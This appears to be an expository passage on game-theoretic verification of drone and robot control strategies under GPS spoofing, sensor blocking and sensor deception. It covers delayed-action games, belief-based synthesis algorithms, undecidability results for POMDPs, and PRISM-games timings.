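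A hazard zone can change the best time to check. If the cell three columns east in the third row is a hazard, the attacker can steer the drone into it by changing all three orders to north-east. The query of Elfar and colleagues requires the drone to avoid hazards until a check succeeds, so the guaranteed probability for a check after three moves falls to 0. The best plan is then to check after two moves, which guarantees a probability of 0.70.

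In a real model the check probabilities have to come from data on human operators. The delayed-action game takes them as given.

### The two simulation theorems

The theorems concern plays that start and end in states where both players know the drone's position, which Elfar and colleagues call proper states. In a proper state, Ω contains one cell in a hidden-information game, and the list is empty in a delayed-action game.

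A lemma covers the stretch between two checks, in which nothing is random. Let the drone give the orders a₁ to aₙ and the attacker reply with b₁ to bₙ. The two games play these moves in different orders:

hidden information: a₁ b₁ a₂ b₂ … aₙ bₙ θ

delayed action: a₁ a₂ … aₙ θ b₁ b₂ … bₙ

According to the lemma, if both games start from the same known cell, they finish with the same believed cell, and the true cell in the delayed-action game lies in the set Ω of the other game. The proof is by induction on the number of moves. With no moves, the games agree because they started from the same cell. If they agree after n − 1 orders and replies, the next order shifts the believed cell the same way in both games, and the next reply shifts the true cell the same way in both. The induction shows that the two true cells are equal, which is stronger than the lemma and is required for the first theorem.

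By the first theorem, which adds the chance moves, a play of the hidden-information game ends in a given known position with the same probability as the reordered play in the delayed-action game. The proof is by induction on the number of checks. By the lemma, both games have the same true cell and the same believed cell when a check takes place, so the check succeeds with the same probability p(t, u). After a success, both games continue from the same known cell, so the probability of a chain of successful checks is the same product in both. Each failed attempt also contributes the same factor 1 − p to both.

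The second theorem states that every hidden-information game can be simulated by a delayed-action game. For each play between known positions in the first game, the second game has a matching play, and a rule-by-rule translation builds it.

### Carrying over safety requirements

A match between known positions does not say what happened on the way. In the delayed-action game, the true cell stays at its old value while the drone adds orders to its list. A drone that the attacker could already have steered into a hazard zone therefore looks safe until the attacker replies. Elfar and colleagues let the model checker run the attacker's replies at any chosen stage as a what-if analysis, which they call a hypothetical branch. How many branches a requirement such as "never enter an unsafe state" needs depends on what "unsafe" refers to:

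- If it refers only to the believed position, the model checker needs no branches. The states in which the drone moves contain all the information.
- If it refers only to the true position, one branch after the last order is enough, because the attacker's replies pass through every true cell of the flight.
- If it refers to both, the model checker has to run a branch after every order and look only at the last state of each.

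The third rule is needed because the delayed-action game pairs positions from different times. Suppose the drone must never be more than one cell from where it believes it is. After three orders north, the believed cell is (0, 3). When the attacker starts to reply, the true cell in the model is still (0, 0), so the model shows an error of three cells although the drone's belief was exactly right at that moment. At the end of each branch, the two positions belong to the same time.

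Hazard zones on the real ground belong to the second case, and a model that left out the branch would overstate the drone's safety.

### Subgames and the synthesis procedure

After a successful check, the only part of the mission's history that still matters is the drone's current cell. Elfar and colleagues therefore split a mission into subgames, each of which starts from a known cell and ends at the next successful check or when the list reaches a maximum length. A computer can solve the subgames in parallel. The list needs a limit because the number of possible sequences of orders and replies grows exponentially with the number of moves. With eight directions and three replies to each, there are 24 combinations per move and almost 8 million for five moves, though many lead to the same state.

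The limit does not guarantee that the whole mission ends, because the drone can pass from subgame to subgame without reaching its target, or repeat a failing check without adding to its list.

The procedure for computing the strategy works outwards from the starting cell:

1. For the first subgame, ask the model checker for the drone's best strategy if the check comes after one move, then after two moves, and so on up to the maximum.
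2. Stop early if no strategy exists for some number of moves.
3. Discard the strategies that miss extra requirements.
4. List the cells in which the drone could be after a successful check, and treat each new one as the start of another subgame.
5. When no new cells appear, join the subgames into one model of the whole mission.

The drone's choices are fixed in the joined model, leaving only the attacker's choices and chance, so the model is a Markov decision process, a game with a single player. The model checker can then compute the lowest and highest probabilities that the drone reaches the target within a given number of checks.

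The early stop in step 2 assumes that if no strategy exists for some number of moves, none exists for a larger number. This is true for hazards, because a longer flight contains the shorter one. Fränzle, Winter and Zimmermann (2023), in *Strategies Resilient to Delay*, give a similar rule for controllers that see their opponent's moves late, which is that a controller that wins with a given delay also wins with any shorter one. The assumption fails for a minimum check probability. In the table of invented figures, a requirement of 0.75 cannot be met after one or two moves but is met after three, so a search that stopped at the first failure would miss the solution. The companion paper's search covers the different numbers of moves first and applies such bounds afterwards, in step 3.

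Solving each subgame separately can also lower the drone's probability of completing the whole mission. Suppose one plan for the first leg passes its check with probability 0.95 but leads to a cell from which the second leg succeeds with probability 0.5. Another passes with probability 0.85 and leads to a cell from which the second leg succeeds with probability 0.9. The first plan is better for its own subgame, but it completes the mission with probability 0.475, compared with 0.765 for the second. The probability computed for the joined model is still valid for the strategies it contains, but it may not be the highest the drone could achieve.

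The case studies also assume that the attacker leaves at least the drone's first move unaltered. Without this assumption, a drone one cell short of its target could never be sure of arriving, because the attacker could alter the last move every time. To prevent this, the assumption has to hold again each time the drone successfully checks its position. The guarantee then covers only attackers who pause after every successful check, which a spoofer has no obvious reason to do.

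### Whether the guaranteed probability carries over

The theorems match plays one at a time, but this does not prove a guarantee, which requires that the drone can enforce a result against every attacker. Suppose the drone and the attacker each put down a coin, and the attacker wins if both show the same face. The game has the same four outcomes whichever player goes first, but the player who goes second can always win by looking at the first coin. Delaying the attacker's moves changes the order of play in the same way.

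Theorists use a stronger relation, called alternating simulation, to show that what a player can enforce in one game carries over to another. *Characterising Probabilistic Alternating Simulation for Concurrent Games* (2019) explains it in terms of a player's ability to enforce a requirement whatever the opponent does, and *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations* (2010) defines a version for games with chance. Elfar and colleagues do not prove a relation of this type, though the companion paper states that the delayed model represents the system without altering its behaviour. Pajic's slides on the work of Bozkurt and colleagues label the link between the two games a "bisimulation", which would require a match in both directions, but the second theorem gives a match in only one.

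One direction of the missing result follows from the rules of the game. The first step is to show that the drone can fly the computed strategy. For a query with a step limit, some optimal strategy depends only on the current state and the number of steps left. On the drone's turn, the state contains the last known cell, the believed cell and the list of orders, all of which the drone knows. The drone learns nothing from the number of steps used, because the attacker always takes one step per order.

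Second, the attacker in the delayed-action game can copy any real attacker by giving the same replies to the same orders. After a failed check, it repeats its earlier replies and then continues as the real attacker does. The drone passes through the same cells, and each check has the same chance of success. The model checker therefore already accounts for the real attacker's result, so the probability it computes cannot be higher than the one the drone achieves in the hidden-information game.

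Equality does not follow, because the attacker in the delayed-action game has two advantages that a real attacker may lack.

#### Knowing the drone's next moves

The attacker replies to the first order after seeing all the later ones. Suppose two cells, (−1, 2) and (1, 2), look alike from the air. A position check succeeds with probability 0.30 if the drone is in one of them and believes it is in the other, and with probability 0.90 otherwise (the figures are invented). The drone must fly north, then either north-east to (1, 2) or north-west to (−1, 2), and check its position there.

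To fool a drone that will turn north-east, the attacker must divert the first move to the north-west and the second to the north, which brings the drone to (−1, 2). To fool a drone that will turn north-west, the attacker must divert the first move to the north-east. In the delayed-action game, the attacker sees the second order before diverting the first move and always chooses the correct direction, so the model checker reports 0.30.

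A real drone could toss a coin after the first move. The attacker would have altered the first move before the toss, so it would guess the result wrong half the time. The drone's probability of a successful check would be 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.60, twice the computed figure.

The coin does not help in the delayed-action game because the attacker sees how it landed. *Randomness for Free* (2010) shows that deterministic strategies achieve the same value as randomised ones in turn-based games with full observation, and that this can fail when a player's observation is incomplete. In some models the attacker has less information. In the games of *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019), the better-informed player sees everything except the action the opponent is about to take. Such an attacker could hold the drone to 0.60 in this example,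 but no lower.

Fränzle and colleagues proved a close parallel for games without chance moves and with a fixed delay. They compare a controller that learns its opponent's moves late with a player who has to announce moves in advance. The two are equivalent if the controller needs a deterministic strategy that never fails, and a delay of δ steps then corresponds to announcing δ/2 moves ahead. The equivalence does not hold for randomised strategies. In their example, the controller wins if it ever puts down a different coin from the one its opponent put down just before. A controller that tosses its coins eventually wins with probability 1, even though it cannot yet see the opponent's last coin. A player who has to announce the coins in advance always loses, because the opponent copies them. A longer version of the work, *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023), proves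 that an opponent who can win without advance knowledge can also win with it, and that in some games the opponent can win only with it.

Elfar and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker knows the drone's moves in advance, and accept this because they are designing for the worst case. This assumption is reasonable if the attacker might have a copy of the flight plan. The computed strategy is deterministic, so an attacker who has it can predict every order up to the next check, and the computed probability is exact until then. A drone can gain from randomising its moves only if the attacker cannot foresee the result, and this method will not find a strategy that gains in this way.

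#### Replaying moves after a failed check

The attacker gains the second advantage only after a check has failed. The model then discards the attacker's replies and lets the attacker choose new ones, which may put the drone somewhere it could not have reached from its actual position at the first check.

Suppose the drone flies north once and checks its position, and if the check fails, it flies north again and checks once more. A check succeeds with probability 0.40 if the drone is one column to the west in the first row or one column to the east in the second, and with probability 0.90 otherwise. The model's attacker claims that the drone is in the western cell at the first check and in the eastern cell at the second. Both checks then fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the model gives a guarantee of 0.64.

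A real drone that was one column to the west after the first move can get no farther east than the middle column after the second. The attacker can therefore exploit only one of the weak cells, so both checks fail with probability at most 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the true guarantee is 0.94. Replays also use up steps in the model, so a step limit runs out sooner than in the hidden-information game.

Both advantages make the computed probability too low, never too high, so the bound is safe to rely on.

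#### Assumptions shared by both games

Both games wrongly assume that the drone notices a failed check, so comparing them cannot reveal the error. In the experiments behind the companion paper, operators reported whether the location on the map was correct. An operator who misses an attack answers "correct", just like one who rightly finds no attack. A drone that believes the wrong answer would clear its list of orders and plan the next leg from the wrong cell, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

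The model also assumes that a repeated check is as likely to succeed as the first. If a check has a worst-case success probability of 0.80 and the drone performs it twice without moving, the model gives a combined probability of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. But if the operator misreads the same picture in the same way both times, or if nobody notices the first failure, the probability stays at 0.80.

Finally, a successful check in the model tells the drone its exact cell. In the companion paper, however, Elfar and colleagues consider only whether two locations are the same, not how to find the true coordinates. When an operator correctly reports a mismatch, the drone knows it is off course, but it needs some other way to locate itself before the next subgame can start from a known cell.

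### Requirements that add up rewards

Elfar and colleagues limit their claims to safety requirements and advise care with rewards such as flight time or fuel. A reward that depends on the believed position can appear in any state, because the belief moves forward once with each order. A reward that depends on the true position should appear only in states where that position is known, and the analysis has to explore all hypothetical branches.

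This is because replays can count the same cells more than once. Suppose the fuel a drone uses in each cell depends on the wind at its true position. The drone flies three cells, fails a check, flies one more cell and passes the second check. It has crossed four cells, but in the model the attacker has answered three orders and then four, so a running total would include seven cells. The researchers leave a full account of which reward objectives carry over to future work, along with missions that pursue several objectives at once.

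## Proofs for a vehicle with unreliable sensors: games over beliefs

The delayed-action game uses a list of orders so that the model checker never has to handle the set of cells where the drone might be. The general method for hidden information works with that set directly. It builds a larger game whose state includes the vehicle's belief, here meaning the set of states the vehicle cannot rule out. The vehicle always knows its belief, so its strategy can depend on that belief.

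Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, give the rule for updating a belief. If the vehicle has belief B, takes action a and then observes o, its new belief is

B′ = Post(B, a) ∩ o

Post(B, a) contains every state that the action can lead to from a state in B, and o contains every state that fits the observation. For example, if a drone may be in either of two cells and flies north, it may then be in either of the cells north of them. If it then sees a river, and only one of those cells has a river, its belief shrinks to that cell.

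A game with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible beliefs, so the game over beliefs can be very large. A vehicle that can win from one belief can also win from any smaller belief inside it, because the smaller belief leaves fewer possible states to account for. Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm therefore saves memory by storing only the largest winning beliefs.

### A drone that chooses its sensors

Udupa, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing Attack-Aware Control and Active Sensing Strategies under Reactive Sensor Attacks*, apply this method to an attacker who blocks sensors. In their motivating example, a drone must reach a flag before its battery runs out. A cloud that drifts at random can stop it, and a network of sensors can report where the cloud is. Each sensor covers a set of states and reports only whether the current state is in that set. One step of the game runs as follows:

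1. The drone chooses a control action and the sensors to query.
2. Chance determines the new state.
3. The attacker, who sees the new state and both of the drone's choices, blocks some of the sensors.
4. The drone receives the remaining readings and removes from its belief every state that contradicts one of them.

A state of the larger game is a pair (s, B) of the true state and the drone's belief. The attacker knows both, but the drone knows only B, so the drone's strategy has to be the same in all pairs with the same belief. The drone aims to reach a target state with probability 1 whatever the attacker does, which is called almost-sure winning. This is slightly weaker than certainty. For example, a fair coin tossed for ever shows heads at some point with probability 1, although an endless run of tails is possible.

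### Computing the winning region

The winning region is the set of pairs from which the drone can reach the target with probability 1. The algorithm starts with too many pairs and removes the losing ones:

1. Solve the game as if the drone could see everything, and discard the pairs from which the attacker could still keep it from the target with positive probability. Call the rest Y.
2. Allow an action at belief B only if it is certain to keep the game inside Y for every true state that may go with B.
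3. Work backwards from the target to build a set R. Add a drone state if an allowed action leads into R, an attacker state if every possible attack leads into R, and a chance state if some outcome lies in R and all outcomes lie in Y.
4. When R stops growing, replace Y with R and return to step 2. Stop when Y no longer changes.

In the resulting strategy, the drone chooses at random among all allowed actions, giving each a positive probability. From any pair in the region, its probability of reaching the target within a fixed number of steps is at least some positive constant γ. If an attempt fails, the drone is still in the region and can try again. The probability that n attempts all fail is at most (1 − γ)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

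The algorithm uses only whether each outcome is possible, not its exact probability, so an error in an estimated probability does not affect the guarantee. The guarantee fails only if the designer has wrongly classified an outcome as possible or impossible.

Random choice matters because an attacker who knows a fixed plan can prepare for it. Suppose the attacker keeps sending a drone to one of two landing pads that look alike. The drone must turn left from one pad and right from the other to reach its target, and a wrong turn takes it back to the start. If the drone chooses its turn by tossing a coin, it has a one-half chance of success in each round, and the chance that it fails ten times in a row is about 0.1 per cent. Chatterjee and colleagues use a game of this form to show that random strategies can win with probability 1 in cases where no deterministic strategy does.

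The argument holds only if the drone has unlimited attempts. If the battery lasts for five rounds, the drone succeeds with probability 1 − 1/32, or about 0.97. If the state included the battery level, the algorithm would then report that no winning strategy exists.

*Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* proves that a controller without a source of randomness sometimes has to remember more than its current belief, although the memory it needs is still at most exponential in the size of the game. The same paper shows that computing a strategy is easier when the attacker sees everything. If the attacker's view is also incomplete, a deterministic strategy can need memory that grows like a tower of exponentials.

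### An example with five sensors

Udupa and colleagues test the algorithm on a system with eight states, numbered here 0 to 7. The drone starts in state 6, and its only useful move takes it at random to 0, 1, 2 or 7. From state 1, one action leads to the target and another to a trap the drone cannot leave. From state 7, the two actions have the opposite effects. The action that succeeds from state 1 also fails from state 2. The drone must therefore never end up with the belief {1, 7} or {1, 2}.

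Sensor A covers states 0 and 1, B covers 1 and 2, C covers 0, 2 and 3, D covers 4 and 5, and E covers 2, 6 and 7. The drone can query only the combinations in the table.

| Sensors queried | States that look alike without an attack | Most damaging block | Belief this can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | none | A | {1, 2} |
| A and C | none | A | {1, 7} |
| B and E | none | E | {1, 2} |
| B only | 1 and 2, 0 and 7 | none needed | {1, 2} |

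Without an attacker, any of the three pairs of sensors is good enough. If the attacker can block only B or E, the drone can still win from state 6, but it must avoid using the pair B and E. If the attacker can block any one sensor, every query can fail and state 6 is no longer in the winning region. States 0, 1, 2 and 7 remain in it, provided the drone knows where it starts. The three computations took 4.3, 6.5 and 14.1 seconds on a laptop.

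The answer for state 6 does not measure how likely the drone is to fail. If the first move ended in state 0 on 999 flights out of 1,000, the drone could act as if it were in state 0 and nearly always succeed, but the algorithm would still report that the drone cannot win.

Computing time grows in proportion to 2 to the power of the number of states. Udupa and colleagues state that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. No algorithm can avoid exponential growth on all such games, though many are easier because the vehicle can reach only a few of the possible beliefs.

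### Hidden readings and false readings

The proof depends on a lemma that the true state is always in the drone's belief. This is true at the start by assumption. If it is true before a move, the new true state is in Post(B, a), because the move started from a state in B. The new state also agrees with every genuine reading, so those readings cannot rule it out. Blocking a reading only gives the drone fewer conditions for ruling out states, so the belief can be larger but still contains the true state.

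A single false reading is enough to make the lemma fail. Suppose the drone is in state 1 and queries A and C, which should report "yes" and "no". If the attacker changes A's reading to "no", only state 7 fits the readings, and the drone's belief becomes {7}. The drone then takes the action that succeeds from state 7, but from state 1 that action leads into the trap.

The lemma also requires that the drone know which sensors are blocked. Udupa and colleagues argue that jamming meets this condition because a receiver can notice it. If a blocked sensor appeared to report "no", blocking A would lead the drone into the same trap. Covert GPS spoofing violates both conditions because it falsifies readings without the drone noticing.

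A designer can restore the lemma by allowing for false readings in the belief update. The simplest way is to ignore every reading that the attacker could have changed, as the drone of Elfar and colleagues does with its satellite position. If the attacker can falsify at most one reading per step, a less drastic rule is to keep every state that disagrees with at most one of the readings.

This rule requires more sensors than a defence against blocking. The vehicle can withstand one blocked reading only if any two states give different readings on at least two sensors, and one false reading only if they differ on at least three. In the example, any two of the states 0, 1, 2 and 7 differ on exactly two of the sensors A, B and C. If the drone could query all three together, it could always work out its state despite one blocked reading. But if it were in state 1 and the attacker falsified C, all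 three sensors would report "yes", and the drone could not tell whether it was in state 0, 1 or 2.

A vehicle can sometimes succeed without finding out which reading is false. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) describes a robot that must pass through one of two doors in a wall, at heights 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. It gets only one height reading, from a beacon that always reads exactly one unit too high or one unit too low, and it does not know which. The robot remembers the reading, adds its own later movements, and steers until the total is 1.5. Its true height is then 0.5 or 2.5, and both are inside a door.

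The strategy works because the model contains both possible errors. If the beacon's error could be any value from −1 to 1, the true height could be anything from 0.5 to 2.5, and the robot might hit the wall between the doors.

The robot's position and movements are continuous, so there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Pan and colleagues' program, Verena, first works out which quantities the vehicle needs to remember and what they imply about the hidden state. It then solves a fully observed game over those quantities. Verena solved 29 of 30 test problems, including altitude control for drones, in a median time of 15.6 seconds. Earlier general methods could not handle continuous actions. The guarantee covers safety requirements, such as never hitting the wall, and contains no probabilities.

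### Leading a robot to a decoy

*Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen, 2025) deals with false readings that defenders create on purpose. A robot intruder navigates to a protected area by the colours of six beacons. The defenders know its control program and swap some of the colours before it sets out, so that it goes to a guard tower instead. Each change has a cost, and the total must stay within a budget. Rahmani and colleagues note that the same computation can reveal weak points in a sensor network that an attacker might exploit.

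For any given swap, the robot's program and the swapped readings together form a Markov chain, so standard methods can quickly compute the probability that the robot ends at the decoy. Choosing the swap is computationally hard. Rahmani and colleagues prove this by turning the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit) into a deception problem. In their construction, the robot enters one of several rooms at random, and changing the beacon in a room sends the robot from that room to the decoy.

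Suppose the robot enters three rooms with probabilities 0.24, 0.16 and 0.10, changing their beacons costs 5, 3 and 3, and the budget is 6 (all invented figures). Changing the first room's beacon gives a probability of 0.24 and leaves too little budget to change another, while changing the other two gives 0.26. With many rooms, no known method finds the best choice quickly in every case. Rahmani and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique.

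This robot is much easier to fool than Udupa and colleagues' drone, because its program is fixed and assumes that every reading is genuine. The attack is also weaker, since the colours cannot change once the robot is moving. The computed probability therefore measures how badly one controller fails against one kind of attack, not what a robot could achieve if its designer had expected the swap.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) provides a method that could compute such a defence. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a game with hidden information in which the vehicle faces only chance, with no opponent. The method takes a finite list of POMDPs, which may differ in how the sensors behave, and computes a single strategy whose worst result across the list is as good as possible. Each possible swap of the beacons can be one entry, so the list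 can get long, since six beacons allow 720 arrangements of colours.

The problem is provably a special case of a game against an all-seeing opponent, and both an exact and an approximate algorithm exist for it. Earlier robust methods usually let the opponent change the model at every step, which is too pessimistic when the attacker has to choose one swap in advance. The strategies maximise either the total reward over a fixed number of steps or a total in which later rewards count for less.

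### Why probability 1 is easier than probability 0.9

When the attacker can see everything, a program can always determine whether a drone can reach its target with probability 1. The answer depends only on which states are possible, and a finite game has finitely many sets of states. Whether the drone can reach its target with probability at least 0.9 is undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited. That answer depends on how likely each state is, and over an unlimited flight those probabilities can take infinitely many values, so a sequence of moves can encode a computation in them.

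The difficulty already exists for a vehicle with no sensors and no opponent, whose strategy is just a fixed sequence of moves. Theorists call this model a probabilistic automaton. Fijalkow (2017), in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, credits the first proof to Azaria Paz in 1971 and gives a short one in four steps:

1. Build an automaton that reads a string of 0s and 1s and tosses a coin at each symbol. On heads it stops, succeeding if the symbol is 1 and failing if it is 0. On tails it reads on. Its success probability is the string read as a binary fraction, so 101 gives 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625.
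2. Take Post's correspondence problem, which no program can solve in general. Given a list of pairs of strings, it asks whether some sequence of pairs produces the same text when one joins all the first strings and all the second strings.
3. Let each move choose a pair. The automaton tosses a coin to decide whether to evaluate the first text, with fraction x, or the second, with fraction y. For the second text it exchanges success and failure. Its success probability is p = x/2 + (1 − y)/2, which is exactly 1/2 when the two texts match.
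4. Run two independent copies and require the first to succeed and the second to fail. The probability of this is p(1 − p), which reaches 1/4 only if p = 1/2.

A program that could decide whether some sequence of moves succeeds with probability at least 1/4 would therefore solve Post's problem. A small change to the construction gives the same result for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

Approximating the answer is also impossible in general. Condon and Lipton (1989), in *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs*, built automata for which the best success probability is either close to 1 or close to 0, and proved that no program can always tell which. The sequence of moves is a record of a computer's run, repeated many times, and the automaton checks the record by tossing coins.

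To do this, it has to check whether two counts, i and j, are equal, although it cannot count. It compares the chance of getting 2i or 2j heads in a row with the chance of getting i + j heads in a row in one of two attempts. The chances are equal if i = j, but if the counts differ by 10, the first is about 512 times the second. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) extended these results to planning problems in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*.

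Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj proved in 2010 that even whether a vehicle can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1 is undecidable. Fijalkow explains why using a vehicle that starts each round by moving to a good or a bad state with equal probability, without seeing which. A test then leaves it in place with probability x if the state is good and 1 − x if it is bad, and otherwise sends it back to the start.

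If x = 0.51, a vehicle that has stayed put through 200 tests is about 3,000 times as likely to be in the good state as in the bad one. By repeating such rounds it can succeed with probability 0.9997, and longer rounds bring that probability closer to 1. If x = 0.50, it can never do better than one half. In the undecidability proof, x is the success probability of another automaton, so a tiny uncertainty about x can leave open whether the vehicle can succeed with probability close to 1 or at most one half.

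The vehicle in this example needs about 10⁵⁹ rounds of tests, more than any battery could power. A step limit makes such questions decidable, but the computation can still take a very long time. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, note that the step-limited problem is PSPACE-complete even without an opponent. Researchers expect such problems to need exponential time in the worst case.

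### What recent results make solvable

*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) extends the known results to models with uncertain probabilities. The designer gives a range of possible probabilities for each transition, and an opponent chooses the most damaging values at every step. Latha and colleagues prove that this problem and the hidden-information game can be translated into each other efficiently. A designer who does not know the exact probabilities can therefore use the existing algorithms for hidden-information games. The table gives their results for an opponent who sees everything and a mission without a step limit.

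| Requirement | Met on every run | Met with probability 1 | As close to 1 as desired | At least a given probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter a hazard | exponential time | exponential time | exponential time | undecidable |
| Reach a target | exponential time | exponential time | undecidable | undecidable |
| Return to a target again and again | exponential time | exponential time | undecidable | undecidable |
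| Enter a hazard only finitely often | exponential time | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* that the same translation works for rewards such as flight time or remaining battery charge, and for measures of risk such as the average result over the worst 5 per cent of flights. A program can decide whether the vehicle can guarantee a required value over a fixed number of steps, but the question is undecidable for a total or a long-run average without a step limit.

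The last row of the table shows a case where tracking only the set of possible states is not enough, even for guarantees with probability 1. Suppose that at every step a gust blows a patrol drone out of its zone for good with probability 0.1, and the drone cannot detect this. After one step its belief contains both "inside" and "outside". After 100 steps it still contains both, although the probability of being inside has fallen to about 0.003 per cent. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by requiring that the vehicle learns its exact state again and again with probability 1.

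Under the stronger of their two versions of this condition, a program can decide from the sets alone whether a vehicle can meet any given long-run requirement in temporal logic with probability 1. Regular position checks that identify the drone's exact cell would meet the condition. But Belly and colleagues show that the condition is not enough when there is an opponent, so the result covers random faults and gusts but not an attacker who reacts.

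If the vehicle faces chance but no attacker, limiting it to a small memory also makes it decidable whether the vehicle can reach its goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1, according to *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024).

Fijalkow and colleagues show how to approximate, to any precision, the highest probability of reaching a target in one class of models without an opponent. In these models, a vehicle that knows its current state can always work out the next one from its action and its observation. An example is a drone that observes everything except which of three known sensor faults it has, as long as the fault never changes and the designer knows the probability of each.

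A drone under GPS spoofing does not fit this class, because it could be in any of three cells after a single order under the compass rule. The probabilities of the attacker's choices are also unknown.

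## Model-checker results for drone and road-vehicle missions

A delayed-action game with a limit on its length is an ordinary stochastic game, so PRISM-games can solve it if it is small enough. Elfar and colleagues computed strategies this way for a drone on an 8-by-8-cell map, and used a 10-by-10-cell map in the companion paper. In both studies the drone flies from a known base to a target, knows where the hazard zones are, and can ask a human operator to do a geolocation task.

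For the smaller map, the researchers assigned that task a success probability for each pair of believed and true cells, based on features such as landmarks, and then smoothed the figures. For the larger map, they estimated the probabilities with a predictor trained on people's ratings of how alike two places look. The results for the smaller map therefore demonstrate the method but do not show how often real operators would notice an attack.

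### The two queries

The first query, quoted earlier, is for the highest probability of completing one leg of the mission that the drone can guarantee. A leg ends with a successful check. The program computes this probability separately for each horizon, which is the number of moves before the check.

Once every leg has a strategy, the researchers put a second query to the joined model of the whole mission:

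⟨⟨adv⟩⟩ Pmin,max=? [ F≤n target ]

Here "adv" is the attacker, the only player with decisions left to make, and n is the number of geolocation tasks the operator may carry out. The minimum is the probability of reaching the target against the most damaging attacker, and only this figure is a guarantee. The maximum is the probability when the attacker's moves happen to help the drone as much as possible. The attacker may also leave every move unaltered, so the probability without an attack is somewhere between the two.

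### When to check

Both studies assume that the attacker leaves at least the drone's first move unaltered. On the 8 by 8 map, Elfar and colleagues varied the number of protected moves for one leg. If the first two moves are protected, checking after four moves gives the highest guaranteed chance of success, and the drone can be sure of avoiding the hazard zones for up to six moves. If only the first move is protected, the best time to check is after three moves, and no six-move flight plan is guaranteed to avoid the hazard zones.

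A single protected move therefore changes the flight plan. If it is unclear how many moves a real attacker would leave alone, it is safer to plan with the version that has fewer protected moves.

On the 10 by 10 map, the guaranteed chance of a successful check falls as the drone flies on without one, while the distance to the target mostly shrinks. Checking as early as possible would be best for detection, but it would require more checks and more of the operator's time. Elfar and colleagues suggest six moves as a good compromise. The detour needed to stay safe is shorter than at neighbouring horizons, and the check is almost as likely to succeed as after seven or eight moves. Beyond nine moves the probability drops, because the drone can no longer be sure of avoiding the hazard zones before the check.

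### How many checks a mission needs

On the 8 by 8 map, the attacker can always keep a drone with only one or two checks from the target, so its worst-case probability of reaching the target is zero. With three checks, the fewest that give a positive guarantee, the probability is between 33.7 and 94.4 per cent, depending on what the attacker does. On the 10 by 10 map, the drone needs more than four checks for a worst-case probability above zero.

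The worst case of 33.7 per cent is close to the probability that three checks in a row all succeed if each has a 0.70 chance of success (0.70³ ≈ 0.34). A budget of three checks allows no failures. If the drone still needed three successes but could make up to six attempts, its probability of success would rise to 0.93. That figure depends on the model's doubtful assumption that a repeated check is as likely to succeed as the first.

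Because the program chose the strategies leg by leg, 33.7 per cent may not be the highest guarantee possible on this map.

### The cost of a longer horizon

The table gives the size of the game for a single leg and the times PRISM-games took to build the model and to answer the first query. The researchers used 4 GHz desktop processors, with 10 GB of memory for the smaller map and 16 GB for the larger. The figures for the 8 by 8 map are for one protected move.

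| Horizon | 8 by 8: states | Build (s) | Query (s) | 10 by 10: states | Build (s) | Query (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11,608 | 2.8 | 0.07 | 5,976 | 13.0 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 57,129 | 14.7 | 0.60 | 28,345 | 67.2 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 236,714 | 62.6 | 1.29 | 119,078 | 379.4 | 3.10 |
| 7 | 876,550 | 231.7 | 6.02 | 490,021 | 1,549.2 | 10.74 |
| 8 | | | | 2,165,888 | 5,497.1 | 44.47 |

Each extra move multiplies the number of states by roughly four or five. This is far below the theoretical limit of 24 combinations per move, because many move sequences lead to the same state and a branch of the game ends as soon as the drone enters a hazard zone.

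At horizon 8, building the model takes 99 per cent of the time, because the program has to list every state the game can reach before it can start on the query. Solving the joined model of the whole mission is quick by comparison. The second query took 2.5 seconds for the smaller map, which has 6,212 states in the joined model, and 4.0 seconds for the larger, which has 12,704.

The larger map does not produce the larger games, and at horizon 7 its model has just over half as many states as the smaller map's. A leg involves only the cells within a few moves of its starting point, so its size depends on the horizon, the nearby hazards and the moves available to the attacker. For example, protecting two moves instead of one shrinks the model for the 8 by 8 map at horizon 7 from 876,550 to 524,942 states.

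### A map of realistic size

Between horizons 5 and 8 on the 10 by 10 map, each extra move multiplied the number of states by about 4.2 and the building time by about 4.3. If these rates continued, a horizon of 9 would produce about 9 million states, more than the roughly six million that the developers of PRISM-games reported in 2017. A horizon of 10 would take about 29 hours to build, and a horizon of 12 would take more than three weeks and produce about 700 million states.

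A larger map can be crossed in legs of the same length, but the crossing needs more of them. Suppose a drone has to cross an area 10 kilometres wide, divided into cells of 100 metres. The map has 10,000 cells, and the crossing takes at least 100 moves, or 13 legs of up to eight moves. In the study, working through the horizons up to 8 took about 7,500 seconds for one starting cell. If each of the 10,000 cells could be the start of a leg, the computation would take about 2.4 years on one computer. Since the legs are independent, 100 computers could finish it in about nine days. The designer would have to repeat at least part of the work whenever a hazard zone moved.

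The operator's workload is a more restrictive limit. If each check succeeded with probability 0.70, the drone would need an average of 18 to 19 attempts to pass 13 checks. At 15 metres per second the flight lasts about 11 minutes, so the operator would have to complete a check every 36 seconds.

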